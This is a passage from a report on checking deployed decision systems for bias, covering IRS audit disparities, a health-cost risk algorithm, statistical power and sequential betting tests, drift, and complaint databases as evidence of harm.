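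To check the signs, a separate Treasury team matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records in North Carolina, where most voters had stated their race. Both signs were positive for taxpayers as a whole and for people who claimed the credit. The check didn't work as well for people who did not claim it, among whom the true gap in North Carolina was slightly larger than the supposed upper limit.

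The study covered about 148 million returns and 780,000 tax audits for 2014. It estimated that the audit rate for Black taxpayers was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points above the rate for everyone else, or 2.9 to 4.7 times as high. The range is wide because the taxpayers' race was unknown, but even its lower end is a large disparity. Among people who claimed the credit, the ratio was between 2.9 and 4.4, so more Black taxpayers claiming it does not fully explain the gap.

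An employer could use the same method, though with much less confidence. It would need to check the estimates against applicants whose race it knew. Pymetrics had self-reported race for about 40% of its applicants, which might be enough if those who answered resembled those who didn't. With a few hundred applicants, the range could easily be too wide to be useful. The estimates are suitable only for comparing groups, since a 77% probability is a poor basis for a decision about one person. The employer also couldn't infer from a name and address whether someone uses a screen reader.

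### When the system's own target becomes the measure

Even with complete data, correct group labels and no delay, an organisation can miss a harm if it checks the system against the wrong outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case, commercial software that helped health systems choose patients for a programme offering extra nurses and appointments. By industry estimates, software of this type was applied to roughly 200 million Americans a year.

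The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

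The software was well calibrated for costs, the outcome it had learned to predict, and looked fair by that measure. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. The figures were also close among the highest scorers.

Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. The laboratory results behind this second comparison matter because the number of diagnoses could be misleading if some patients rarely see a doctor.

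This happened because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, about $1,801 a year less for the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers suggested other causes, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients. Even a very accurate forecast of spending would reproduce the effects of all these causes. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

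The researchers also trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the 3% of patients ranked highest by the model that predicted total cost, 21.0% for the model that predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% for the model that predicted chronic conditions. However, the cost model's top group accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for the chronic-conditions model's top group, so a hospital that mainly wanted to find expensive patients would have had some reason to keep cost as the target.

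Doctors corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, the share would have been 26.9%. A deployer therefore can't assume that human review will catch the problem, especially when reviewers see only patients already selected by score.

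After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the developer, whom they did not name. The developer repeated the work on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and also found that Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, with a total excess of 48,772. The two teams then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This result comes from a test on existing data and does not measure how many more Black patients got care. The teams planned to put improvements into a later version. By contrast, Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight top insurers and two major hospitals declined to comment.

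A hospital that checked this software against costs every year would have passed it each time. Hiring tools are open to the same mistake, because developers often train them on supervisors' ratings or on the characteristics of people already in the job. The Center for Democracy & Technology says employers should not be able to establish that a test is valid merely by showing that its scores correlate with existing measures of performance. It cites a résumé screener in which the two signs of a good employee were being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse.

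### What the tax authority changed

The tax disparity had a similar cause. The IRS's main system for choosing which Earned Income Tax Credit returns to audit targeted overclaimed credits rather than total underpaid tax. Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of others. When they simulated choosing the same number of returns by predicted credit overclaims, the rates were 2.84% and 1.09%, close to those estimates. When they chose by predicted total underpayment, the gap reversed, to 0.45% and 1.71%.

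The largest underpayments came mostly from people who hid business income, and they were disproportionately non-Black. Black claimants more often made errors about which children they could claim, under rules that fit unmarried families badly. The IRS keeps its selection model confidential, so these results come from models built to imitate it, but their close match with the real audit rates makes the explanation convincing. The explanation is only partial, because even an algorithm that perfectly identified who had overclaimed credits would have produced a gap about half as large as the real one.

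The IRS had a practical reason for its choice of target. A tax audit cost it about $370 for a claimant with substantial business income and $23 for other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues found that the extra tax from auditing claimants with business income would more than cover the extra expense, but an agency with a fixed number of examiners would have to do fewer tax audits.

In May 2023, four months after the first version of the study, IRS commissioner Werfel told Senator Ron Wyden that the agency was "deeply concerned". In September the IRS (2023) wrote that its own research had confirmed the general findings and it had begun changing how it chose cases. A year later Treasury's Audit Disparities subcommittee (2024), a group of outside advisers, reported progress in filling in parents' missing Social Security numbers. These gaps had made it harder to confirm that Black parents were entitled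 to claim their children.

The most detailed account of what followed is *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the IRS. The IRS introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and planned two trials of machine-learning models, one of which looks for false business expenses, as the study had suggested. The main division responsible also cut the audits it opened on people claiming the credit by 53%, from 183,607 to 86,521.

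The cut spared many people a tax audit, but its apparent effect on fairness depends on the measure used. If the IRS halved every claimant's chance of a tax audit, the rate would fall from 3.00% to 1.50% for Black claimants and from 1.04% to 0.52% for others. The gap in percentage points would also halve, but Black claimants would still face nearly three times the rate of others. An assessment that reported only the gap would show a large improvement in fairness even though the IRS had not changed how it selected people.

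By May 2025 the IRS had done a preliminary analysis of race under the new model, but it considered it premature to share any findings until most of the tax audits had closed. The open audits are a good reason to delay judging whether equally non-compliant people are treated equally, but a weaker reason to delay publishing whom the model selected. TIGTA's main criticism was that the agency had set no goal for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its selections every year and said it would use the disparities found in the earlier studies as the baseline.

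## Sample size, repeated testing and undetected harm

Elzayn and colleagues had about 148 million tax returns to compare, but an employer that uses the hiring tool may have only a couple of hundred applicants a year. If the employer finds no harm, the reason may simply be that it had too few cases to detect any.

### How many applicants a check needs

Suppose another of the twenty employers, a supermarket chain, gets 100 male and 100 female applicants a year. Its true selection rates are 30% for men and 24% for women, so its true impact ratio is 0.80. The true rates are those it would approach if it kept choosing in the same way from an endless supply of similar applicants.

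In any one year luck shifts both rates, so the supermarket uses a two-sided significance test at the 5% level. The test flags a gap, in either direction, only if luck would produce one that large less than 5% of the time when the true rates are equal. The chance that it finds the supermarket's gap takes four steps to work out:

1. A yes-or-no decision with selection rate p has a variance of p × (1 − p). That is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 for men and 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.1824 for women.
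2. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the gap, is √(0.21/100 + 0.1824/100) = 0.063, or 6.3 percentage points.
3. Luck alone produces a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors 5% of the time, so the test flags an observed gap above 1.96 × 6.3 = 12.3 points.
4. The true gap is 6 points, so the observed gap has to come out 6.3 points too large, about one standard error. That happens about 16% of the time.

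The test's statistical power is therefore 16%, and the supermarket would report no harm in about five years out of six.

Researchers usually aim for a power of 80%. To reach it, the true gap must equal 2.80 standard errors: 1.96 to get to the threshold, and another 0.84 so that luck pulls the observed gap back under the threshold only 20% of the time. Solving for n, the number of applicants in each group, gives:

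n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For the supermarket, this is 7.85 × 0.3924 ÷ 0.0036, or about 855 men and 855 women. At 100 of each a year, reaching that sample size would take more than eight years. Power rises slowly, reaching 27% with 200 in each group and 48% with 400.

The size of the smaller group limits the test's power, even when the total number of applicants is large. With 1,000 men and 50 women, the power is still only about 16%. At a single employer, many racial groups and most groups of disabled applicants will have fewer than 50 people.

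Passing such a weak test is very little evidence that an employer has no gap. Suppose all twenty employers have 100 applicants of each sex, four of them have the supermarket's gap, and the other sixteen have none. The test would flag an average of 0.64 employers with the gap and 0.8 without it, so false alarms would outnumber real findings. Among the employers that passed, 18% would have the gap, compared with 20% before testing. With 855 applicants of each sex, 5% of the employers that passed would have it.

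### Three ways to read the same gap

The four-fifths rule looks only at the size of the ratio, whereas a significance test asks whether luck could explain the gap. A confidence interval gives the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of uses. For an impact ratio, a common approximation is:

ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × √[(1 − p₁)/x₁ + (1 − p₂)/x₂]

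Here x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of people selected, and the last step converts back from logarithms. The hospital chain interviewed 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the square root is 0.149 and the interval runs from 0.67 to 1.21. The table adds a small clinic and a large retailer to the earlier example.

| Employer | Applicants in each group | Men / women selected | Impact ratio | Below 0.8? | Significant at 5%? | 95% interval |
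|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 20 | 10 / 7 | 0.70 | Yes | No | 0.33 to 1.47 |
| Hospital chain | 100 | 50 / 45 | 0.90 | No | No | 0.67 to 1.21 |
| Warehouse operator | 100 | 50 / 25 | 0.50 | Yes | Yes | 0.34 to 0.74 |
| Retailer | 10,000 | 3,000 / 2,850 | 0.95 | No | Yes | 0.91 to 0.99 |

The warehouse's gap is so large that 100 applicants of each sex are enough to detect it. The hospital passes both tests, but its data are compatible with a true ratio well below 0.8. The retailer's gap is probably real but small.

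The four-fifths rule makes no allowance for chance. If an employer's true selection rate is 30% for both men and women and 100 of each apply every year, one group's observed rate will fall below 0.8 of the other's in about 30% of years. With 855 of each, that almost never happens. But at the supermarket, where the true ratio is exactly 0.80, the observed ratio will fall below 0.8 about half the time, however many people apply. Also requiring the gap to be statistically significant, as Bommasani and colleagues did, avoids many of these false alarms. However, the combined rule can't have more power than the significance test alone, which has 16% power at the supermarket.

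The rule may stay in use for some time. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC said that rescinding its guidelines would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply them.

### What to write down when the data can't settle it

An assessor could choose a tolerance in advance, such as a ratio of 0.8, and compare the interval with it. If the whole interval is below 0.8, the assessor reports a disparity. If the whole interval is above 0.8, it supports a finding that any disparity against women is within the tolerance. If the interval includes 0.8, as it does for the clinic and the hospital, the result is inconclusive.

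Under this rule an employer has to earn a clean result, and that takes data too. An employer that truly selects 30% of both groups would need about 740 applicants in each to have an 80% chance of getting an interval above 0.8. Most of the twenty employers would come out as inconclusive every year, and sending them all to an auditor would be expensive. Whether that is worth it depends on the cost of missed harm. In the meantime, an inconclusive assessment should at least record:

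- the number of applicants and selections in every group, including groups too small to test
- the interval and the tolerance, with the date on which the employer chose the tolerance
- the smallest gap that the test had an 80% chance of finding
- what would settle the matter, such as another year of data or a closer look at individual decisions.

The third item is probably the most useful to an outsider. With 100 applicants in each group and a 30% selection rate for men, the test reaches 80% power only if the women's rate is 14% or lower, which is less than half the men's rate. The data therefore support only the statement "we would probably have noticed if women's chances were less than half of men's", which is much weaker than "we found no harm".

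### Testing many things at once

Running more tests creates the opposite problem, false alarms. The supermarket might compare men with women, several racial groups with one another, and older applicants with younger ones, both for interviews and for jobs, which soon adds up to ten tests. If the system is harmless, each test has a 95% chance of a clean result. If the tests are also independent, the chance that all ten are clean is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Tests on the same applicants overlap, so the chance of a false alarm will usually be somewhat lower.

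The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Each of the ten tests then uses a 0.5% level, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate below 5%. But this raises the threshold for each test from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors, which reduces the supermarket's power from 16% to 3%. With 855 applicants in each group, power falls from 80% to 50%, and restoring it to 80% takes about 1,450 per group.

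Holm's method recovers a little of the power lost to the Bonferroni correction. The assessor holds the strongest result to the 0.5% standard, the next strongest to 5% ÷ 9, and so on until one fails. It never has less power than Bonferroni, but if only one of the ten gaps is real, that gap usually still has to meet the 0.5% standard. Another approach limits the expected share of flags that are false alarms, rather than the chance of any false alarm. This seems better suited to a screening assessment, where a flag leads to a closer look rather than a penalty.

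Deployers can also abuse corrections for multiple testing. A deployer that wanted to avoid finding harm could add ten irrelevant comparisons to ten relevant ones, divide the 5% significance threshold by twenty, and report that nothing was significant after a proper correction. Setting the list of tests before the year starts would prevent this.

Testing the same comparison repeatedly has a similar effect. If the supermarket tests its accumulated data at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%, not 5%, and it rises with further checks. Testing only once, at the end of the year, avoids the problem, but the tool may reject people unfairly in the meantime.

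### A test that allows repeated checks

A sequential test lets an assessor test repeatedly as data arrive without raising the overall false-alarm rate. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) builds one around an imaginary bettor who suspects that a system treats two groups differently. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on the system's decisions before seeing them.

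For the hiring tool, each round takes one man and one woman from the applicants. Score an interview as 1 and a rejection as 0. The update rule is:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (man's result − woman's result)]

The stake, λ, lies between −1 and 1. A positive stake is a bet that the tool favours men, and a negative one that it favours women. With λ fixed at 0.2, five rounds might go like this:

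| Round | Man | Woman | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interview | Rejection | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | Rejection | Rejection | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| 3 | Interview | Rejection | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| 4 | Rejection | Interview | 0.8 | 1.15 |
| 5 | Interview | Rejection | 1.2 | 1.38 |

The assessor flags the system when wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm rate the assessor will accept. For a 5% rate, the threshold is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20, so a wealth of 1.38 is far too low to flag the system.

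Repeated checking is safe because nobody can expect to profit from a fair game. If men and women have the same true selection rate, wins and losses balance on average, and average wealth stays at 1 whatever the stakes. Suppose the bettor plans to stop on reaching 20. If the chance of ever reaching 20 were more than 1 in 20, average final wealth would be more than 20 × 1/20 = 1, which is impossible in a fair game. So the chance is at most 5%, however often the assessor looks and however long the monitoring lasts. This result is called Ville's inequality. It requires that the bettor choose each stake before seeing that round's decisions and that wealth never fall below zero.

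The stake doesn't have to be constant. Chugg and colleagues start it at 0 and adjust it after each round with a method called Online Newton Step. If g is the man's result minus the woman's, the rule is:

next λ = λ + 2.22 × z ÷ (1 + the sum of all z² so far), where z = g ÷ (1 + λg)

The bettor then limits the result to between −0.5 and 0.5. The formula printed in the paper appears to have two signs reversed, so the version used here is the one that fits the paper's betting rule. After the first round in the table, z would be 1 and the next stake would be 2.22 ÷ 2 = 1.11, which is cut to 0.5. The early stakes are large and become steadier as evidence accumulates.

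Wealth grows faster when the gap between the two rates is larger. With the best possible stake, a bettor at the warehouse, where the rates are 50% and 25%, would reach 20 after about 50 pairs on average. At the supermarket it would take about 670 pairs, or nearly seven years of applicants, and a bettor who had to learn the right stake along the way would need more. Sequential testing therefore doesn't make up for a small employer's lack of data, though it does let the employer carry evidence forward. A wealth of 3 in December proves little, but the next year's check starts from 3.

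The method extends to some of the complications above. To ignore gaps smaller than a tolerance ε, the assessor subtracts ε from the difference in each round and runs two bets, one in each direction, with a threshold of 2/α. The number of rounds then depends mainly on 1/(gap − ε)². If the supermarket set a tolerance of 5 points for its 6-point gap, it would need roughly 36 times as much data as with no tolerance. For five groups, the assessor runs four bets side by side and raises the threshold to 4/α, which is 80. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) covers sequential tests on many streams of data at once, such as one for each job or employer.

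If the data run out before wealth reaches the threshold, Chugg and colleagues allow an optional random draw that gives the test one last chance to reject. A test that ended with a wealth of 5 would then have a 25% chance of flagging the system. The draw adds power without breaking the 5% guarantee, but in a legal check it would be hard to explain to an employer why a random number led to an audit.

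### How the betting test performed

Chugg and colleagues compared their test with a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the observed one. They applied the permutation test to successive batches of data in two ways. One used the same significance level for every batch, as an incautious assessor might. The other halved the level with each new batch, which is a valid correction when the system doesn't change.

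The researchers ran the main comparison on two datasets, each with its own model, whose predictions differed between groups of people with the same actual outcome. On credit records, the gap was 3.4 percentage points between people with and without a university education. On US census data, it was 9 points between people with and without a sight problem. To measure false alarms, the researchers created a fair system by adding the gap to the lower group's predictions. They ran each test 300 times at each setting.

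The uncorrected batch tests produced far too many false alarms. They occasionally found a real gap sooner than the betting test, but only at settings where they also flagged more than half of the fair systems. The corrected batch tests were slow. The betting test stayed within its guaranteed false-alarm rate and, for any given rate, almost always found the gap first. When the researchers switched from a fair census model to an unfair one after 400 rounds, every test took longer. Even the corrected batch tests sometimes exceeded a 10% false-alarm rate, but the betting test did not.

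These results are good, but the comparison is narrow. It excludes other sequential tests by design, and it uses archived or synthetic data instead of a live system. The experiments still make a strong case against rerunning an ordinary test every month and acting on the first significant result.

The betting test can't show that a system is fair, because low wealth may mean either fairness or too little data. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tries a test that can. It compares how well the data fit a gap above the tolerance with how well they fit one below it. The auditor keeps drawing records until the evidence is strong enough either way, and reports "inconclusive" if the records run out first.

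The tests used models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and allowed a gap of up to 5 percentage points between men and women. When the gap in positive predictions was about 17 points, the auditor detected it in all 20 runs, after about 200 records on average. With a gap of about 9 points, it took around 2,400 records, and 25% to 30% of runs were inconclusive. More runs were inconclusive when the auditor compared only people who earned more than $50,000. The share was 80% for a model with a gap of 7.5 points and 70% for one with a gap of 8.2 points, even with up to 3,362 records available.

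A test that used all 3,362 records at once classified both models correctly every time, but this shows little because the researchers had calculated the correct answers from the same records. The sequential auditor never cleared a model whose gap exceeded the tolerance, which is more reassuring. However, it wrongly rejected a compliant model in two of 20 runs, and Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't claim that their stopping thresholds guarantee a particular error rate.

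### Updates, drift and late outcomes

The power calculation assumes that the same system was in use all year. Suppose the developer updates the tool in July, and the supermarket's 6-point gap appears only then. If the supermarket tests the second half of the year separately, it has 50 applicants in each group, and the test has a power of about 10%. If it tests the whole year, including the months before the update lowers the average gap to 3 points, and the power is about 8%. The same test would flag a harmless system 5% of the time.

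A betting-based test can continue through an update, because its false-alarm guarantee still holds when the system changes. A flag then means that some version treated the groups differently, and the assessor still has to find out which. Detection may also be slow. The proof by Chugg and colleagues allows the delay after a change to grow with the length of the fair period before it, and does not guarantee detection if the gap later closes.

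Applicants can change even when the software doesn't. A new bus route might bring in people with different work histories, or the same answers on the form might start to predict different job performance. Engineers call such changes drift. Many monitoring tools look for drift in the system's inputs, because that requires no information about how people performed in the job.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) illustrates the weakness of this approach. In a simulated mental-health application, a monitor compared 22 input variables at every step. Noise alone triggered scattered alerts, which were unrelated to the actual amount of drift. Tests on the three most important variables found nothing. A second monitor, which watched for a fall of more than 5% in the model's precision, responded soon after performance began to fall, but only when true outcomes were available immediately. With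 delays of months or years, which are realistic in mental health, it never responded before the simulation ended.

Late outcomes also shrink the sample. If only 40% of outcomes arrive within the reporting year, an employer needs about 2,140 people in each group to get 855 usable cases. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) calls this the standard view and argues that it is incomplete because the delay itself carries information. Suppose the outcome in hiring is whether someone stays for a year. If someone quits in March, the outcome is known in March, but if they stay, it isn't known until the year is up. An assessor who used only the completed cases before then would conclude that everyone leaves.

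Staff can also affect the measured results when they act on the scores. If recruiters rely on the scores more as the year goes on, selection rates can change even if the model and the applicants stay the same. Managers might also give less training to new hires with low scores, who would then do worse and make the scores look accurate. If the developer retrains the tool on current employees, as pymetrics did for its clients, the new version learns from people the old version helped choose. Rao and colleagues, who drew on three workshops and 87 papers, list detecting drift and tracking feedback between people and AI among the field's open challenges.

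*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) treats missing data as a separate kind when the model influences whose outcomes are observed. It notes that an earlier survey assumed no such influence.

Statistical weighting can correct for some of this. Chugg and colleagues tested their method on insurance data that over-represented certain regions, in one case drawing 70% of people from the south-west. They weighted each person by how common that kind of person is in the population, divided by the chance that the sampling rule would pick them. Detection took longer, but the false-alarm guarantee held. An employer could use the same approach to study job performance if it knew each applicant's chance of being hired. But if recruiters never hire anyone who scores below 60, that chance is zero for low scorers and their weight can't be calculated. This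 is another reason to hire a few of them at random.

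## Complaints and individual reports as evidence

An employer can analyse its records correctly and still miss a harm that the records don't capture, such as an online test that freezes for people who use screen readers. Complaints can reveal such a harm even if nobody thought to measure it.

Reports from affected people are also evidence outside the deployer's control. An employer assessing its own screening system may choose which outcome, groups and period to examine, but it does not control what a rejected applicant tells a regulator or a charity. But one report proves little about a system, so someone has to decide when many reports are evidence of a pattern.

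### From a share of reports to a rate of harm

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a group's share of the reports about a system is more than β times its share of the reference population. The reference population is everyone who could have reported, such as all the applicants.

Suppose the twenty employers have 4,000 applicants, of whom 400 have a disability, and 200 applicants report a problem, of whom 35 have a disability. Disabled applicants make up 10% of the population and 17.5% of the reports, so they are over-represented by a factor of 1.75. Either the tool harms them more often or they are readier to report. To separate these explanations, Dai and colleagues use the report-to-incidence ratio, the number of reports divided by the number of people harmed. It includes mistaken reports as well as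 true ones. The link to harm then takes three steps:

1. Over-representation equals the group's reporting rate divided by the overall reporting rate. Here that is 35/400 ÷ 200/4,000, or 8.75% ÷ 5% = 1.75.
2. A reporting rate is a harm rate multiplied by a report-to-incidence ratio. Over-representation therefore equals relative risk × relative reporting. Relative risk is the group's harm rate divided by the population's, and relative reporting is the group's report-to-incidence ratio divided by the population's.
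3. If over-representation is at least β and relative reporting is at most b, relative risk must be at least β ÷ b.

In the paper's example, β is 1.75 and no group's report-to-incidence ratio is more than 25% above average, so b is 1.25. The relative risk is then at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4, which means the group suffers harm at least 40% more often than the population average.

That average includes the group itself. If the group is half the population and its relative risk is 1.4, the other half's must be 0.6, so the group suffers harm 2.3 times as often as everyone else. For the same reason, a large group can suffer a serious disparity without a high relative risk. The warehouse operator rejected 75% of women and 50% of men, or 62.5% of all applicants, so women's relative risk of rejection was only 1.2. If both sexes were equally likely to report a rejection, women would file 60% of the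 reports. A test with β set at 1.75 would almost certainly miss this gap, even though the impact ratio is 0.5.

With stronger assumptions, the test can also help estimate the absolute rate of harm. Suppose a group files reports at 1.5 times the average rate. If its unharmed members report at the average rate and its harmed members at twice that rate, half the group must have been harmed.

Dai and colleagues check the reports as they arrive, using sequential tests, including a version of the betting method. The bettor wagers on whether the next report will come from a particular group. The only information the test needs about people who don't report is how many of them belong to each group.

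### How many reports the test needed

The first experiment used real reports from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a US government database. Patients can report voluntarily, while manufacturers and health professionals must report certain events. COVID-19 vaccines raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, among young men. The researchers put the reports that mentioned myocarditis in date order and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. They allowed a 10% chance of any false alarm.

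With β at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. With β at 3, it flagged them after 80 and 302 reports. These are small numbers for a national vaccination campaign, and Dai and colleagues suggest that the test might have identified the affected group sooner than the studies that eventually did. But they chose the word "myocarditis" with hindsight. In early 2021, somebody would have needed a reason to look for that condition, perhaps from the first published case studies.

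The second experiment used 2019 records of 183,000 mortgage applicants at three of the largest US lenders. The researchers defined harm as being refused despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and compared 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. Nobody had collected complaints, so the researchers simulated three patterns of reporting. In the most favourable pattern, the reporting rate among refused applicants fell from 90% for those with healthy ratios to 10% for those with the worst. In another, every refused applicant reported. The least favourable pattern reversed the first, so that people with the worst ratios reported most.

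The table gives the average number of reports before the betting test flagged its first group, with that group's true relative risk in brackets.

| β | Healthy ratios report most | Every refused applicant reports | Worst ratios report most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
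| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

The flagged groups suffered more of the harm, even when the reports came mostly from people with poor finances. With a higher β, the method flagged slightly worse-affected groups but needed far more reports. At the highest β in the first column, one of the 100 runs had not flagged any group after 40,000 reports. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low β and raising it later, which the method allows without extra false alarms.

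These results are better than the theory guarantees. When every refused applicant reported, one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.3 times the average. With b at 2.3, even a β of 1.8 guarantees only that the relative risk is at least 0.78, which is below 1 and so is not evidence of extra harm. The researchers could check the flagged groups against the full records, but someone running a real complaints database would have only the flag and a guess at b.

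The measure of harm is also open to question because it divides the number of refused applicants with healthy ratios by the total number of applicants in the group. A group in which more people have healthy ratios could therefore have a higher relative risk even if the lender treated financially similar people the same way.

### Who reports and who stays silent

It may not be reasonable to assume that no group over-reports by more than 25%, because willingness to report seems to vary a great deal. For *Being Muslim in the EU* (2024), the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA) surveyed 9,604 Muslims in 13 countries in 2021 and 2022. Only 6% of those who had experienced discrimination in the previous year reported it or made a complaint. The figure was 21% in Sweden and 2% in Italy.

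These differences are between countries, and groups of applicants to one employer may differ less. But if one group's reporting ratio were 3.5 times the average, as Sweden's rate was in the survey, β would have to be 4.9 to support a relative risk of 1.4.

Under-reporting is a separate problem that the limit on b does not address. Suppose a tool harms one group 60% more often than average, but the group files half as many reports per harm as average. Its over-representation is 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, so it appears in the complaints to be harmed less than average. This could easily happen to people who have given up on complaining. In FRA's survey, most people who did not report stayed silent because they thought nothing would change.

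Low reporting also leaves few reports to test. If 6% of the people it rejected complained, the warehouse operator would receive seven or eight complaints a year, and all twenty employers together would receive about 124. At that combined rate, a pattern as strong as the one for myocarditis might show up within a year, but collecting the 519 reports in the second column of the mortgage table would take more than four years. This is a good reason to pool complaints across employers instead of leaving each one to examine its own.

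Many people don't know that they have anything to report. In a survey of 3,513 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute (*7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 2025), only 24% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for loans and 18% knew of its use in welfare assessments, compared with 93% who knew about driverless cars (NatCen, *How does public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)*). Applicants who do know that AI is used still can't compare their scores with other people's.

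New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to tell candidates when certain automated hiring tools will evaluate them. The city relies on complaints to enforce the law, but early on the responsible agency had received none, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. A December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found a possible reason. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had also reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, whereas the comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The lack of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

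The test also depends on knowing the makeup of the reference population. If disabled people were 15% of applicants instead of 10%, their 17.5% share of the reports would be only 1.17 times their share of applicants. PYMNTS notes that many employers don't record applicants' race or gender. Even in the vaccine experiment, the government data gave coverage by age and by sex but not for the two combined, so the researchers had to estimate the combined shares by multiplication.

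Dai and colleagues treat estimating these shares as a standard statistical problem. That seems reasonable for vaccines, since the government tracks who receives them, but optimistic for job applications. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) also concludes that accurate monitoring of AI harms depends on better data about who is exposed to the systems. An outside body would usually have to get those figures from the employer or the developer, so the evidence would not be fully independent of either.

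### Who collects the reports and what they do with them

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, turn from the statistics to the institution that would be needed. Under their proposal, people affected by a particular system report their experiences to an administrator. The administrator analyses the reports together over time and acts when they show a problem with the system. The paper gives four examples, one of which already exists:

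| Administrator | System | Signal | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| US health agencies | Vaccines (VAERS) | A side effect appears in reports more often than its baseline | Investigate further and notify those concerned |
| A non-profit organisation | A bank's loan algorithm (hypothetical) | One group suffers disproportionate harm | Gather evidence for a discrimination case |
| A hospital system | AI software that writes clinical notes | Errors that matter to patients recur | Tell the vendor and give clinicians guidance |
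| OpenAI | ChatGPT (speculative) | Dangerous behaviour is widespread | Restore an earlier version and examine why tests missed it |

A developer that ran its own reporting system would know when it had updated the software and could fix faults directly. But it could also define the system's scope too narrowly, ignore the results or keep them secret. An outside body could put pressure on the developer through the press or the courts, but it would have little information beyond the reports and might run out of money. Dai and colleagues point to UberCheats, a browser extension that journalists once praised but that no longer exists.

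The usefulness of individual reports depends heavily on what the database's administrator does with them, as two US examples show. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints about banks and other financial companies to those companies, which must respond. A customer may get an answer, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that came from the complaints taken together. Academic researchers have found worrying trends in the same data, so the limitation is how the bureau uses it. Staff at the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), by contrast, treat a single report as only a starting point and look for side effects that appear unusually often.

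Harm from vaccines is easier to identify and report than harm from hiring software. Patients know that they received a vaccine, a doctor can diagnose a side effect, and some people have a duty to report it. A rejected applicant may not know that software was involved, and no test can show that the rejection was unfair.

Public databases of AI incidents can't be used to calculate whether a group is over-represented, because that requires a particular system and a known population, and the databases mostly collect news stories about many different systems. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds that serious incident reports under the EU's rules go to different parts of the EU system, with no mandate to combine them or share them publicly.

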